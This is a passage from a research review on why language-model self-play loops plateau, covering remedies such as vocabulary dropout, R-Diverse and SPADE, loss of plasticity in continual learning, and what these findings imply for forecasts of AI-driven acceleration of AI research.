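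But bad labels can't fully explain the decline, since it also occurred in the simplest loop, which had true answers, and in Absolute Zero, which had a computer to check its code. Dineen and colleagues found that the choice of questions mattered even when the labels were reliable. They took the final questions from several runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh model on each set. R-Zero's questions raised the fresh model's average score from 30.1 to 38.2, and those from a more varied proposer raised it to 41.3.

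A third explanation, lost diversity, has the most direct support. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each new question was equivalent to an earlier one. In R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the built-in penalty for repetition went down. That penalty covers only repetition within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse the last round's questions without being penalized. It also compares only wording, so it can miss that a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits leads to the same pair of equations as one about vehicles and their wheels.

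Mishra's count of topics supports the same conclusion. The untrained model wrote questions on 89 of the 128 topics, but after training with R-Zero it covered only 65. Dineen and colleagues found that most of the loss happened between the first two rounds, when measures based on wording hardly changed.

The last explanation is that the gap between solving and checking closes. A verifier can improve the solver only if its judgements are better than the solver's own answers. Once the solver gives the same answer nearly every time, taking a vote among its answers adds nothing, much as AlphaZero stops learning when its search no longer finds better moves than its network. This could explain a plateau in R-Zero, but not why performance fell in the simplest loop, where the verifier had the true answers and the solver was still getting more than half of the test problems wrong.

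These causes can reinforce one another, since a proposer that repeats a faulty type of question produces both less variety and more bad labels. Many rounds of training might also damage a network whatever it trains on, as happened to some of the students that Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied in physics puzzles. Training the same model for 15 rounds, with the same settings, on a steady supply of varied human-written problems could rule this out, but Wang and colleagues did not include that control.

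### Remedies inside the loop

One remedy for a repetitive proposer is vocabulary dropout. For each batch, Dineen and colleagues block a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, except for symbols that the format requires. Because the blocked words keep changing, the proposer cannot keep reusing one template. After five rounds with Qwen3-8B, blocking 25% gave an average score of 43.8 on six mathematics tests, compared with 39.4 for the ordinary loop.

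The ordinary loop had barely improved on the untrained model, which scored 38.9, so nearly all of the progress came from dropout. Dropout also raised the share of the proposer's questions at a suitable difficulty from 6.4% to 17.6%. It worked less well with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3 but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. Even with dropout, the share of correct answers kept falling, because more varied wording doesn't make the vote more accurate.

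R-Diverse keeps a record of the proposer's earlier questions. A second model turns each new question into a short program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if the program resembles those for earlier questions. The two puzzles about legs and wheels would therefore count as repeats. The solver also trains on some old questions so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

Li and colleagues report that training with R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. With R-Zero, the score reached 49.1 after three rounds and then fell to 42.9, almost back to its starting level. Removing both the penalty for questions that resemble those from earlier rounds and the practice on old questions lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points. Comparing questions by wording instead of by solution lowered it by 2.1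 points.

Li and colleagues describe this improvement as sustained, but five rounds are too few to establish that. In the 15-round runs by Wang and colleagues, R-Diverse peaked in round 8, one round earlier than R-Zero and about a point higher, and then declined. The two studies may use different amounts of training per round, so their round numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the longer runs suggest that R-Diverse also plateaus, but at a higher level.

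Mishra's method, Prism, rewards questions on neglected topics. Its proposer covered 107 of the 128 topics, while R-Zero's covered 65. After four rounds with Qwen3-4B, Prism averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics tests and R-Zero averaged 49.9. The advantage depends on the strength of the reward. Mishra tried four strengths on one of the tests, and Prism scored below R-Zero at two of them.

The baseline is also uncertain. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a new run with the same training budget, but five of the seven match, to two decimal places, the R-Zero scores that Li and colleagues report, so it is unclear whether the comparison used equal computing time.

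*OCNR*, a method presented at the 2026 ICML conference, trains a detector to recognise problems that the loop has already used. The proposer loses reward when the solver's internal representations of a new problem are too similar to those of earlier ones. The researchers report that this prevents the collapse on mathematics and coding tests and lets models improve over many more rounds.

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites existing problems. It can move a word problem to a new setting, add an irrelevant sentence, or change the mathematics and work out a new answer. An archive then keeps the problems with the highest learnability scores in each setting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training with the full method, compared with 62.6% after training on randomly filled templates.

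But the untrained model scored 68.0%, so most of that advantage came from avoiding the damage the templates did. The remaining 1.6 points are well within the margin of error. The method did better on problems close to its starting material, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.1%.

Röpke and colleagues also found a sign that progress may later stall. Before training, problems with high learnability scores were less likely than others to be faulty, so the score helped filter out bad problems, but after training they were more likely to be faulty. They suggest that a stronger solver leaves fewer new and correct problems of the right difficulty to find, so faulty ones make up a larger share. Their method directly trains the model only to solve problems, not to write them, and they propose training both.

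These remedies are only roughly "inside the loop". R-Diverse relies on a separate coding model to compare questions. Prism's map of topics comes from about 12,500 existing competition problems. DéjàQ starts from templates for school problems and regularly puts fresh copies of them back into its archive. Of the methods described in enough detail to tell, vocabulary dropout depends least on outside resources.

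### Bringing something in

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that a closed loop cannot gain information about its target skill without outside input, such as new data or true answers. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, but that inequality does not stop a learner with limited computing power from improving, as AlphaZero's progress shows. True answers were also not enough to keep the simplest loop improving, so the proof does not show which outside input will work.

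Wang and colleagues ran an improved self-play loop until their measure indicated a stall, then gave the solver questions from public mathematics collections, choosing ones that looked new and resembled those it was getting wrong. The solver's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 53.6 to 55.7. When they instead let the loop continue with its own questions, the score ended at 51.3.

Only the questions came from outside. The solver still produced its own answers, which were still judged by vote. In this case, new questions were enough to restart progress without better labels or a larger model. Wang and colleagues report one restart, so it is unknown how long the improvement would last or whether a second restart would work as well.

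SPICE's proposer writes questions based on documents, and R-Few shows its proposer a few human-labelled examples. Mishra collected published scores for both with Qwen3-4B. On the same seven tests, SPICE averages 50.6 and R-Few 49.1 with its larger set of examples, while R-Zero averages 49.9 and Prism 52.5. Outside material has no clear advantage in these scores, but the studies used different amounts of computing time. Mishra adds that R-Few delays the plateau while pulling the questions towards topics people have chosen.

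In *SPADE*, a model writes its own training environments and a hint for each, then plays with and without the hint. The difference between its scores estimates regret without the need to train a second agent. The model also earns a reward for environments that it wins about half the time without the hint. It bases its reasoning games on documents from a collection of 15,000 on mathematics and science.

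The documents made the environments much more varied. On a scale where 1 means that all environments are completely different, the environments scored 0.68 with documents and 0.04 without. Removing the memory of past environments and the training in environment design, but keeping the documents, gave a score of 0.70. The variety therefore came from the documents, not from the proposer's adaptation to the solver.

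After 400 training steps, *SPADE*'s largest model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The same model scored 50.2 before this training, and 53.0 when trained on the better of two fixed sets of environments. Both training runs had the same number of steps, but *SPADE* required extra work to write environments and play them with hints.

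The next table lists these results. Scores are average percentages unless stated otherwise. The tests differ, so the size of a gain is not comparable across all rows.

| Remedy | Model | Length of run | Baseline and result | What happened to the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary dropout | Qwen3-4B | 5 rounds | R-Zero loop 38.3, with remedy 39.3 | Not tested in longer runs |
| Vocabulary dropout | Qwen3-8B | 5 rounds | R-Zero loop 39.4, with remedy 43.8 | Not tested in longer runs |
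| R-Diverse | Qwen3-4B | 5 rounds | R-Zero's best 49.1, with remedy 52.6 | Higher, but still followed by decline in a 15-round run |
| R-Diverse | Qwen3-8B | 5 rounds | R-Zero's best 54.7, with remedy 56.5 | Not tested in longer runs |
| Prism | Qwen3-4B | 4 rounds | R-Zero 49.9, with remedy 52.5 | Not tested in longer runs |
| DéjàQ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One continuous run | Random templates 62.6, with remedy 69.6 (MATH-500 only) | Not tested |
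| New questions after a stall | Qwen3-4B | One extra phase | At the stall 53.6, afterwards 55.7 | Progress restarted once |
| SPICE | Qwen3-4B | – | R-Zero 49.9, with documents 50.6 | Not tested in this comparison |
| R-Few | Qwen3-4B | – | R-Zero 49.9, with examples 49.1 | Delayed, according to Mishra |
| *SPADE* | Qwen3-4B | 400 steps | Best fixed set 42.5, with remedy 44.1 | Not tested against a closed loop |
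| *SPADE* | Qwen3-8B | 400 steps | Best fixed set 53.8, with remedy 55.5 | Not tested against a closed loop |
| *SPADE* | Qwen3-30B | 400 steps | Best fixed set 53.0, with remedy 58.3 | Gains held late in the run |

None of these results shows that a plateau has ended permanently. Methods that use no outside material can raise the level at which progress stops, and probably delay the plateau in some cases. Adding outside material has clearly restarted a stalled loop in one case, but there is little evidence that it works better over the long run. Most of the models tested have three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and larger models might write better questions or run into different limits.

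A fair comparison would start each remedy from the same stalled model and run it for dozens of rounds. Each remedy would get the same computing time, including the time spent writing and checking tasks. The test by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it has only one outside phase and does not include the best inside remedies from the same starting point.

The results count against the idea that adapting tasks to the learner is enough to sustain improvement. R-Zero's proposer trains against the latest solver in every round, and the loop still stalls. But the results don't show that the outside world has to keep changing, because the documents and question collections that helped were fixed. They made the learner's world richer, and how long that benefit lasts depends on how much they contain. *SPADE*'s reasoning games came in batches of 24, with a new batch every four steps, or about 2,400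 environments over the whole run. If each environment started from a single document, more than four-fifths of the collection was still unused at the end.

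## When does a changing environment make learning worse?

New material helps a learner only if its network can absorb it without losing too much of what it has already learned. A changing environment can worsen two problems that could prevent this. One is catastrophic forgetting, where training on something new destroys old skills. The other is loss of plasticity, where the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

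### What happens inside the network

Forgetting happens because different tasks share the same weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w, task A requires w = 1, and task B requires w = −1. Training on B ruins the model's performance on A because nothing in the data for B keeps w near 1. The model can learn A again as easily as before, so it has forgotten without losing plasticity.

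Forgetting in a language model damages circuits, which are groups of components that work together. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a three-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy given answers, taught the task faster than reinforcement learning but disrupted the existing circuits more.

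Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, describe three changes that accompany loss of plasticity:

- Dead units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the error, so training stops adjusting them.
- Growing weights. Large weights are often associated with slower learning. One reason is that an adjustment of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less.
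- Redundant units. As units become more alike, the layer's effective rank, roughly the number of independent patterns it uses, falls. If p_k is pattern k's share of the total strength, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k log p_k). Two equally strong patterns give 2, but a 99:1 split gives only 1.06.

These changes don't fully explain the problem. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without much effect on any of the three. *AltNet* (2025) still describes the precise cause as unknown.

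### Two thousand image tasks

Dohare and colleagues' main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They drew pairs at random from 1,000 classes to make a sequence of 2,000 tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained for 250 passes through 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. Between tasks, the researchers reset the weights feeding the network's two outputs and kept the rest.

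*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network. Guessing would score 50%, so the network lost almost a third of its advantage over chance. The tasks did not get harder on average, and the network was tested on each task right after training on it, so forgetting cannot explain the drop.

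Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during ordinary training. It scores each unit by a running average of

|output of the unit| × sum of |its outgoing weights|

and gives the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so the reset barely disturbs what the network has learned. New units are exempt from another reset for a while, because they start with a score of zero. Resets are rare: in one experiment, a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 10^−5 had about one reset every 200 updates. The method maintained plasticity in the image tasks, apparently indefinitely. A simpler penalty on large weights also let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks.

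Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did worse and worse after the first change. The algorithm also failed when friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. With continual backpropagation and a slight weight penalty, the ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

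With constant friction, the standard learner stalled even though it still had more to learn, so the damage did not require outside change. A reinforcement learner's own behaviour changes the data it learns from, even when the rules stay the same.

### Newer evidence from robots and language models

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to three simulated movement tasks. The amount of noise stayed constant within each run, so the environments were stationary. Resetting the whole network every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and the benefit grew as observations became noisier. Noise sped up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks but could help preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the most difficult settings, the main problem was instead instability in the learner's estimates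 of future reward.

The loss can also be mild. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for several agents learning together, found a notably smaller loss than earlier studies despite training for over ten billion steps. It suggests that giving each task its own outputs may have reduced interference.

For language models, the most systematic test comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy. All the models, which had 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The larger ones improved first, because the other languages helped. The estimated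 onset was

T = 1.3 × 10^−5 × P^0.83

where T is the number of five-billion-token tasks and P is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table that represents the vocabulary. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens. That roughly agrees with separate work in which models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens. Applying the formula to much larger models is speculative, and the measured effects were small.

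The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. It took 475 billion tokens of the mixture for the 27-million-parameter model to become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion tokens when the languages alternated. Change seems to have sped up the loss but not to have been necessary for it.

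Similar trouble can arise in later stages of training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When RL Fails after SFT* that too much supervised fine-tuning makes a language model overconfident in its word choices and harder to improve with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training on the model's own answers. Language-model self-play also does this, so it may have the same advantage. But *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can shrink the set of problems a model can solve, because it disproportionately reinforces success on problems the model could already solve. This could be one reason the range of solvable problems shrank in some of the self-play loops.

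### Why self-play and designed curricula are at risk

In self-play, old styles of play disappear from the training data as the opponent improves. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that self-play learners can forget how to beat past versions of themselves. UED carries a similar risk, since a teacher that drops every mastered level leaves no data to maintain the skills those levels taught.

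Both methods can also reduce the learner's plasticity, because it has to keep fitting new data. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) adds that agents learning together can overfit to early patterns of coordination, and that they destabilise one another's training by changing at the same time.

Replaying old tasks protects old skills but leaves less time for new ones. If half of all training goes to replay and there are 100 old tasks, each gets 0.5% of the training. With 1,000, each gets 0.05%. Opponent pools have the same problem, and training against old opponents that are far too weak or too strong wastes time. The drone researchers therefore favour sampling harder past opponents more often.

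Language-model developers can also generate material for replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original training data with answers from the unmodified model, which let the developers choose which abilities to protect.

Replay does not necessarily restore plasticity, since a dead unit can stay dead however many old examples the network trains on. Resets do restore it, but resetting a whole network also erases its skills, which it must then relearn from stored experience. Resetting only little-used units preserves more of those skills. A system that has to keep both its old skills and its plasticity may therefore need replay as well as resets.

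### How long should a task last?

Suppose a skill takes 100 updates to learn, each task requires a different skill, and practice on one task doesn't help with the next. The number of skills mastered in a million updates then depends on how often the task changes:

| Updates between changes | Skills mastered | Share of training after mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | None |
| 100 | 10,000 | None |
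| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

The learner never masters anything if the task changes every 10 updates. If the task changes every 10,000 updates, the learner masters each one in the first 100 and learns nothing more in the remaining 9,900. The table counts each skill when the learner masters it, so the learner could have far fewer skills at the end if it forgets earlier ones.

No fixed timetable works well if the skills differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them take 50 updates to learn and half take 500. With a change every 100 updates, the learner never masters the harder skills, and with a change every 500, it wastes 450 updates on each easier one. A teacher that moves on as soon as the learner succeeds needs only 275 updates per skill on average. This is the main advantage of responsive change over outside change, though the teacher must use some computing time to test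 the learner.

Fast change does less harm when tasks come back. If training rotates through ten tasks, with 10 updates per turn, each task gets 100 of the first 1,000 updates, and the learner can master all ten if it forgets little between turns. Rapid rotation then works much like training on a fixed mixture. Fast change also does less harm when goals share parts, as in the experiments with logic circuits.

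The size of each change matters too. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, networks keep their plasticity longer when one task blends into the next than when it switches abruptly. But making change gradual or infrequent does not fully prevent the loss. Dohare and colleagues gave networks a task in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals, and their errors still rose after a good start. In another test, the pixels of handwritten digits were scrambled in a new way for each task. Accuracy fell from task to task even when the scrambling changed only once every million images.

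Changes to the environment therefore help most when they come soon after the learner masters a task, build on what it knows, and bring back old tasks often enough that it doesn't forget them. Frequent, abrupt switches between unrelated tasks are the most likely to harm learning.

### When the best learner never stops

For some problems, a learner has to keep adapting despite these costs. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as all the policies a given network could represent with different weights. Learning means switching among these behaviours in response to experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one member of the basis.

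In their example, an agent moves through one of ten grid worlds, each with its own best policy. At every step, the world has a 0.1% chance of switching to another, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. An agent that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank to zero. The better-performing agent might still relearn the same ten policies forever.

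Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. If one fixed behaviour could include both detecting which world is active and responding correctly, adding it to the basis would make the problem no longer continual. Abel and colleagues reply that, in practice, limits on memory and computing usually determine the basis.

Those limits are central to the big world hypothesis. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, describes it in a summary of a 2023 talk by Khurram Javed as the idea that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent cannot represent the best policy, even with infinite data. A traveller who can remember only one city's street map does best to learn a new map in each city, even if the streets never change. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) that an agent with such limits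 must take in, retain and discard the right information.

A small learner can therefore have reason to keep adapting forever, even in a fixed world. This supports only part of the claim that a rich fixed world is enough for continued capability growth, because once the traveller's memory is full, learning another map means losing one, unless the traveller stores them more compactly or gets more memory.

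Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make the idea precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment, and so is always smaller than it. They propose that the agent maximise its "interactivity":

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

where K(future) is the Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length, of the agent's future observations and actions, and K(future | past) is that length when the program can also use the past. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. They prove that an agent pursuing a practical approximation of this goal does worse if it stops learning. The result depends on the goal, however, because the approximation directly rewards predictions that improve through continued learning. It does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning at Go, must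 learn forever.

Another experiment tested agents that observed only their own actions, so all change came from the agents themselves. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear design soon failed to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained it, and did better with more layers. But a stack of linear layers can only compute a linear function, so the networks that kept adapting were much more limited in what they could represent at any one time.

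## What does this imply for forecasts of automated capability gains?

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from computing power, research labour or past trends. If a learner can run out of things to learn, as the language-model loops did within ten rounds, they also need an estimate of how fast new learnable tasks appear.

### A pool of tasks

Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 unsolved tasks and solves 20% of the remaining ones in each round. It solves 200 in the first round, 160 in the second and only 27 in the tenth, for a total of 893. If people add 200 new tasks after every round, the pool returns to 1,000 each time, and the learner solves 200 tasks per round, or 2,000 over ten rounds.

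More compute might let the learner solve a larger share per round. If U is the number of unsolved tasks at the start of a round, s the share that the learner solves and n the number of new tasks, the next round starts with

(1 − s)U + n

unsolved tasks. The pool settles at n/s tasks, of which the learner solves n per round, whatever the value of s. The table shows what happens when s doubles.

| Share solved per round | New tasks per round | Solved in round 10 | Solved in all ten rounds |
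|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 27 | 893 |
| 40% | 0 | 4 | 994 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 200 | 202 | 2,497 |

With a steady supply of new tasks, the faster learner gets a one-off gain of about 500 tasks and then improves at the same pace as the slower one. Compute would matter much more if the pool held far more tasks than the learner could attempt. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether tasks or compute are scarce, and may not be able to tell from early results. A learner that solves 1% of the remaining tasks in a fixed pool each round slows down by less than 9% over its first ten rounds, so its progress looks steady. The two curves for *E. coli* were similarly hard to tell apart early on.

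### When the learner writes the tasks

Now suppose that the learner writes two tasks for each one it solves, and nobody else adds any. A task is useful only if it is new and the learner's checker judges the answers to it correctly. If k is the number of tasks written per task solved, and f is the share of them that are useful, the pool changes in each round by a factor of

1 + s(kf − 1)

The pool grows if kf is above 1 and shrinks if kf is below 1. The next table uses k = 2 and s = 20%.

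| Share that are new | Share of new tasks checked correctly | Useful tasks per task solved | Solved in round 10 | Solved in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 1.2 | 285 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 1.0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.64 | 102 | 1,462 |
| 20% | 75% | 0.3 | 51 | 1,112 |

All four learners solve tasks equally well. One speeds up and two are slowing toward a halt only because the tasks they write differ in quality.

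A learner with spare compute could make up for low quality by writing more questions. At R-Zero's final rates, with about 16% of questions new and roughly a third of answers correct, it would have to write nearly 20 questions for each one it solved. But this works only if something can pick out the correctly checked questions. In the model, a wrongly checked task is also harmless, but in practice it teaches the learner a mistake. And a learner could write sums with larger and larger numbers, all of them new and correctly checked, without learning anything after the first few hundred.

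### What the current trends measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of recent progress, the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve to each AI agent's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

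where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off with length. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allows for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

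The trend may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as OpenAI found for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google found. If performance on real work simply lagged behind the benchmarks, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, which a fixed delay would not explain.

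METR's new tests also include work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. An evaluation consists of tasks and a way to check the answers, so designing one is similar to what the proposer and verifier do in self-play. METR's staff probably set a higher standard than a training exercise has to meet, but the result suggests that models are better at solving tasks than at inventing them.

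A second figure concerns who does the research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the AI company Anthropic proposes several ways to track automation and estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a month of internal records and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

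The share was under 1% in February. The jump since then doesn't require an equally sudden gain in ability, because many types of task may have been just below the threshold. The rater is also a version of the system it rates.

The third measure comes closest to research skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote and ran the code for everyone. An attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. A model's score, called its compute multiplier, is the computing time used by the best human attempt divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result.

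The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing time they used, doubled every 14.6 months and did not speed up. Both trends can hold if each further gain on a problem takes much more compute than the last, because a model can then overtake the expert early and still finish only a little ahead. Forecasts based on the multiplier will differ greatly from forecasts based on final scores.

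None of these measures isolates closed self-play. Time horizons compare successive models, and people add computing power, new data and training environments between one model and the next. Anthropic's figure describes a company where people still choose the goals. The models in *TasteVal* did not train on the tasks, had internet access and worked on problems that people had devised. An AI company also receives a stream of requests from its users, which is outside change, and its staff write harder tasks once a model has mastered the old ones, which is responsive change. The recorded trends are therefore more like the toy model with 200 new tasks per round than the one where the learner writes its own tasks.

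This matters most for forecasts that extend the trends to full automation. As AI takes over creating tasks and checking results, the supply of tasks and checks that kept the trends going comes to depend on the learner. The trends so far cannot show whether kf would then be above or below 1.

### Mathematics

Mathematics keeps offering new problems even though its rules are fixed. A proof checker applies the same few rules of inference to every proof, but logicians showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic, so there will always be something left to prove that no finished method covers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that checking a proposed mathematical solution costs almost nothing, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

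Results from late 2026 show how far AI can get in such a domain. In October, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that maintain proof-checking software and its library endorsed it the next day.

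In 2024, Schaul used this problem to illustrate what a closed system might achieve. The actual proof did not come from a closed system. Riemann posed the question in 1859, and Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Little is public about the training behind these proofs. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics, but companies have not disclosed how many of those problems people wrote, how many the models generated, or how often the collection changed. Claude also learned from a vast amount of human writing before any such training. The proofs are evidence against the idea that fixed rules limit a learner to minor results, but they don't show that a model could have produced them by setting its own problems.

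As in Schaul's example, a proof checker can ensure that answers are correct but not that the questions are worthwhile. So far, mathematicians have supplied the worthwhile questions, and they find new ones by understanding old proofs. A 17-million-line proof without an explanatory paper may lead to fewer new questions, at least until a person or model understands it.

### The case for acceleration

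If AI can improve AI, progress could speed up even with a fixed amount of hardware. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, breaks this loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. One simple equation for such a loop is

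growth rate of S ∝ S^(a − β)

where S is the quality of AI software, a is how strongly better software increases research effort, and β is how much harder each further improvement becomes. If a exceeds β by 0.1, every doubling of S takes 93% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If a falls short by 0.1, every doubling takes 7% longer. Small differences in quantities that nobody can measure well therefore lead to opposite forecasts.

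The best recent evidence comes from a METR investigation inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that no observed bottleneck would stop further acceleration. According to a summary by Globaia, an organisation that produces visual explanations of global change, METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI mostly helped human researchers and could not yet, on its own, contribute substantially to the most important parts of model training.

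Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to the supply of tasks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They reach similar dates by extrapolating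 research skill, self-reported productivity and Anthropic's automation levels. These methods are less independent than they look, because they all extend trends from a period when people were still supplying tasks.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model. This raised the chance that better research judgement alone would keep accelerating progress from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and they chose tasks with quick feedback.

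Sceptics also have a poor recent record. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast from early 2026 that time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released soon afterwards had already reached about 12 hours. Anyone predicting a plateau should explain why it would arrive now, when earlier predictions of slower progress failed.

### What could slow it down

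Research needs experiments, which require compute. Davidson thinks the recent speedup rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress, because labour has increased a great deal without compute growing any faster. But compute could still become the limit later, and some improvements may work only at larger scales, where testing is expensive. He considers accelerating progress more likely than before but far from certain. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

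The disagreement over experiments is large. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight, while Anthropic's statement implies about 40. If the pace of progress rises with a constant power of researchers' speed, the exponents are 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19, and researchers working a hundred times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 7.3, 4.6 or 2.4.

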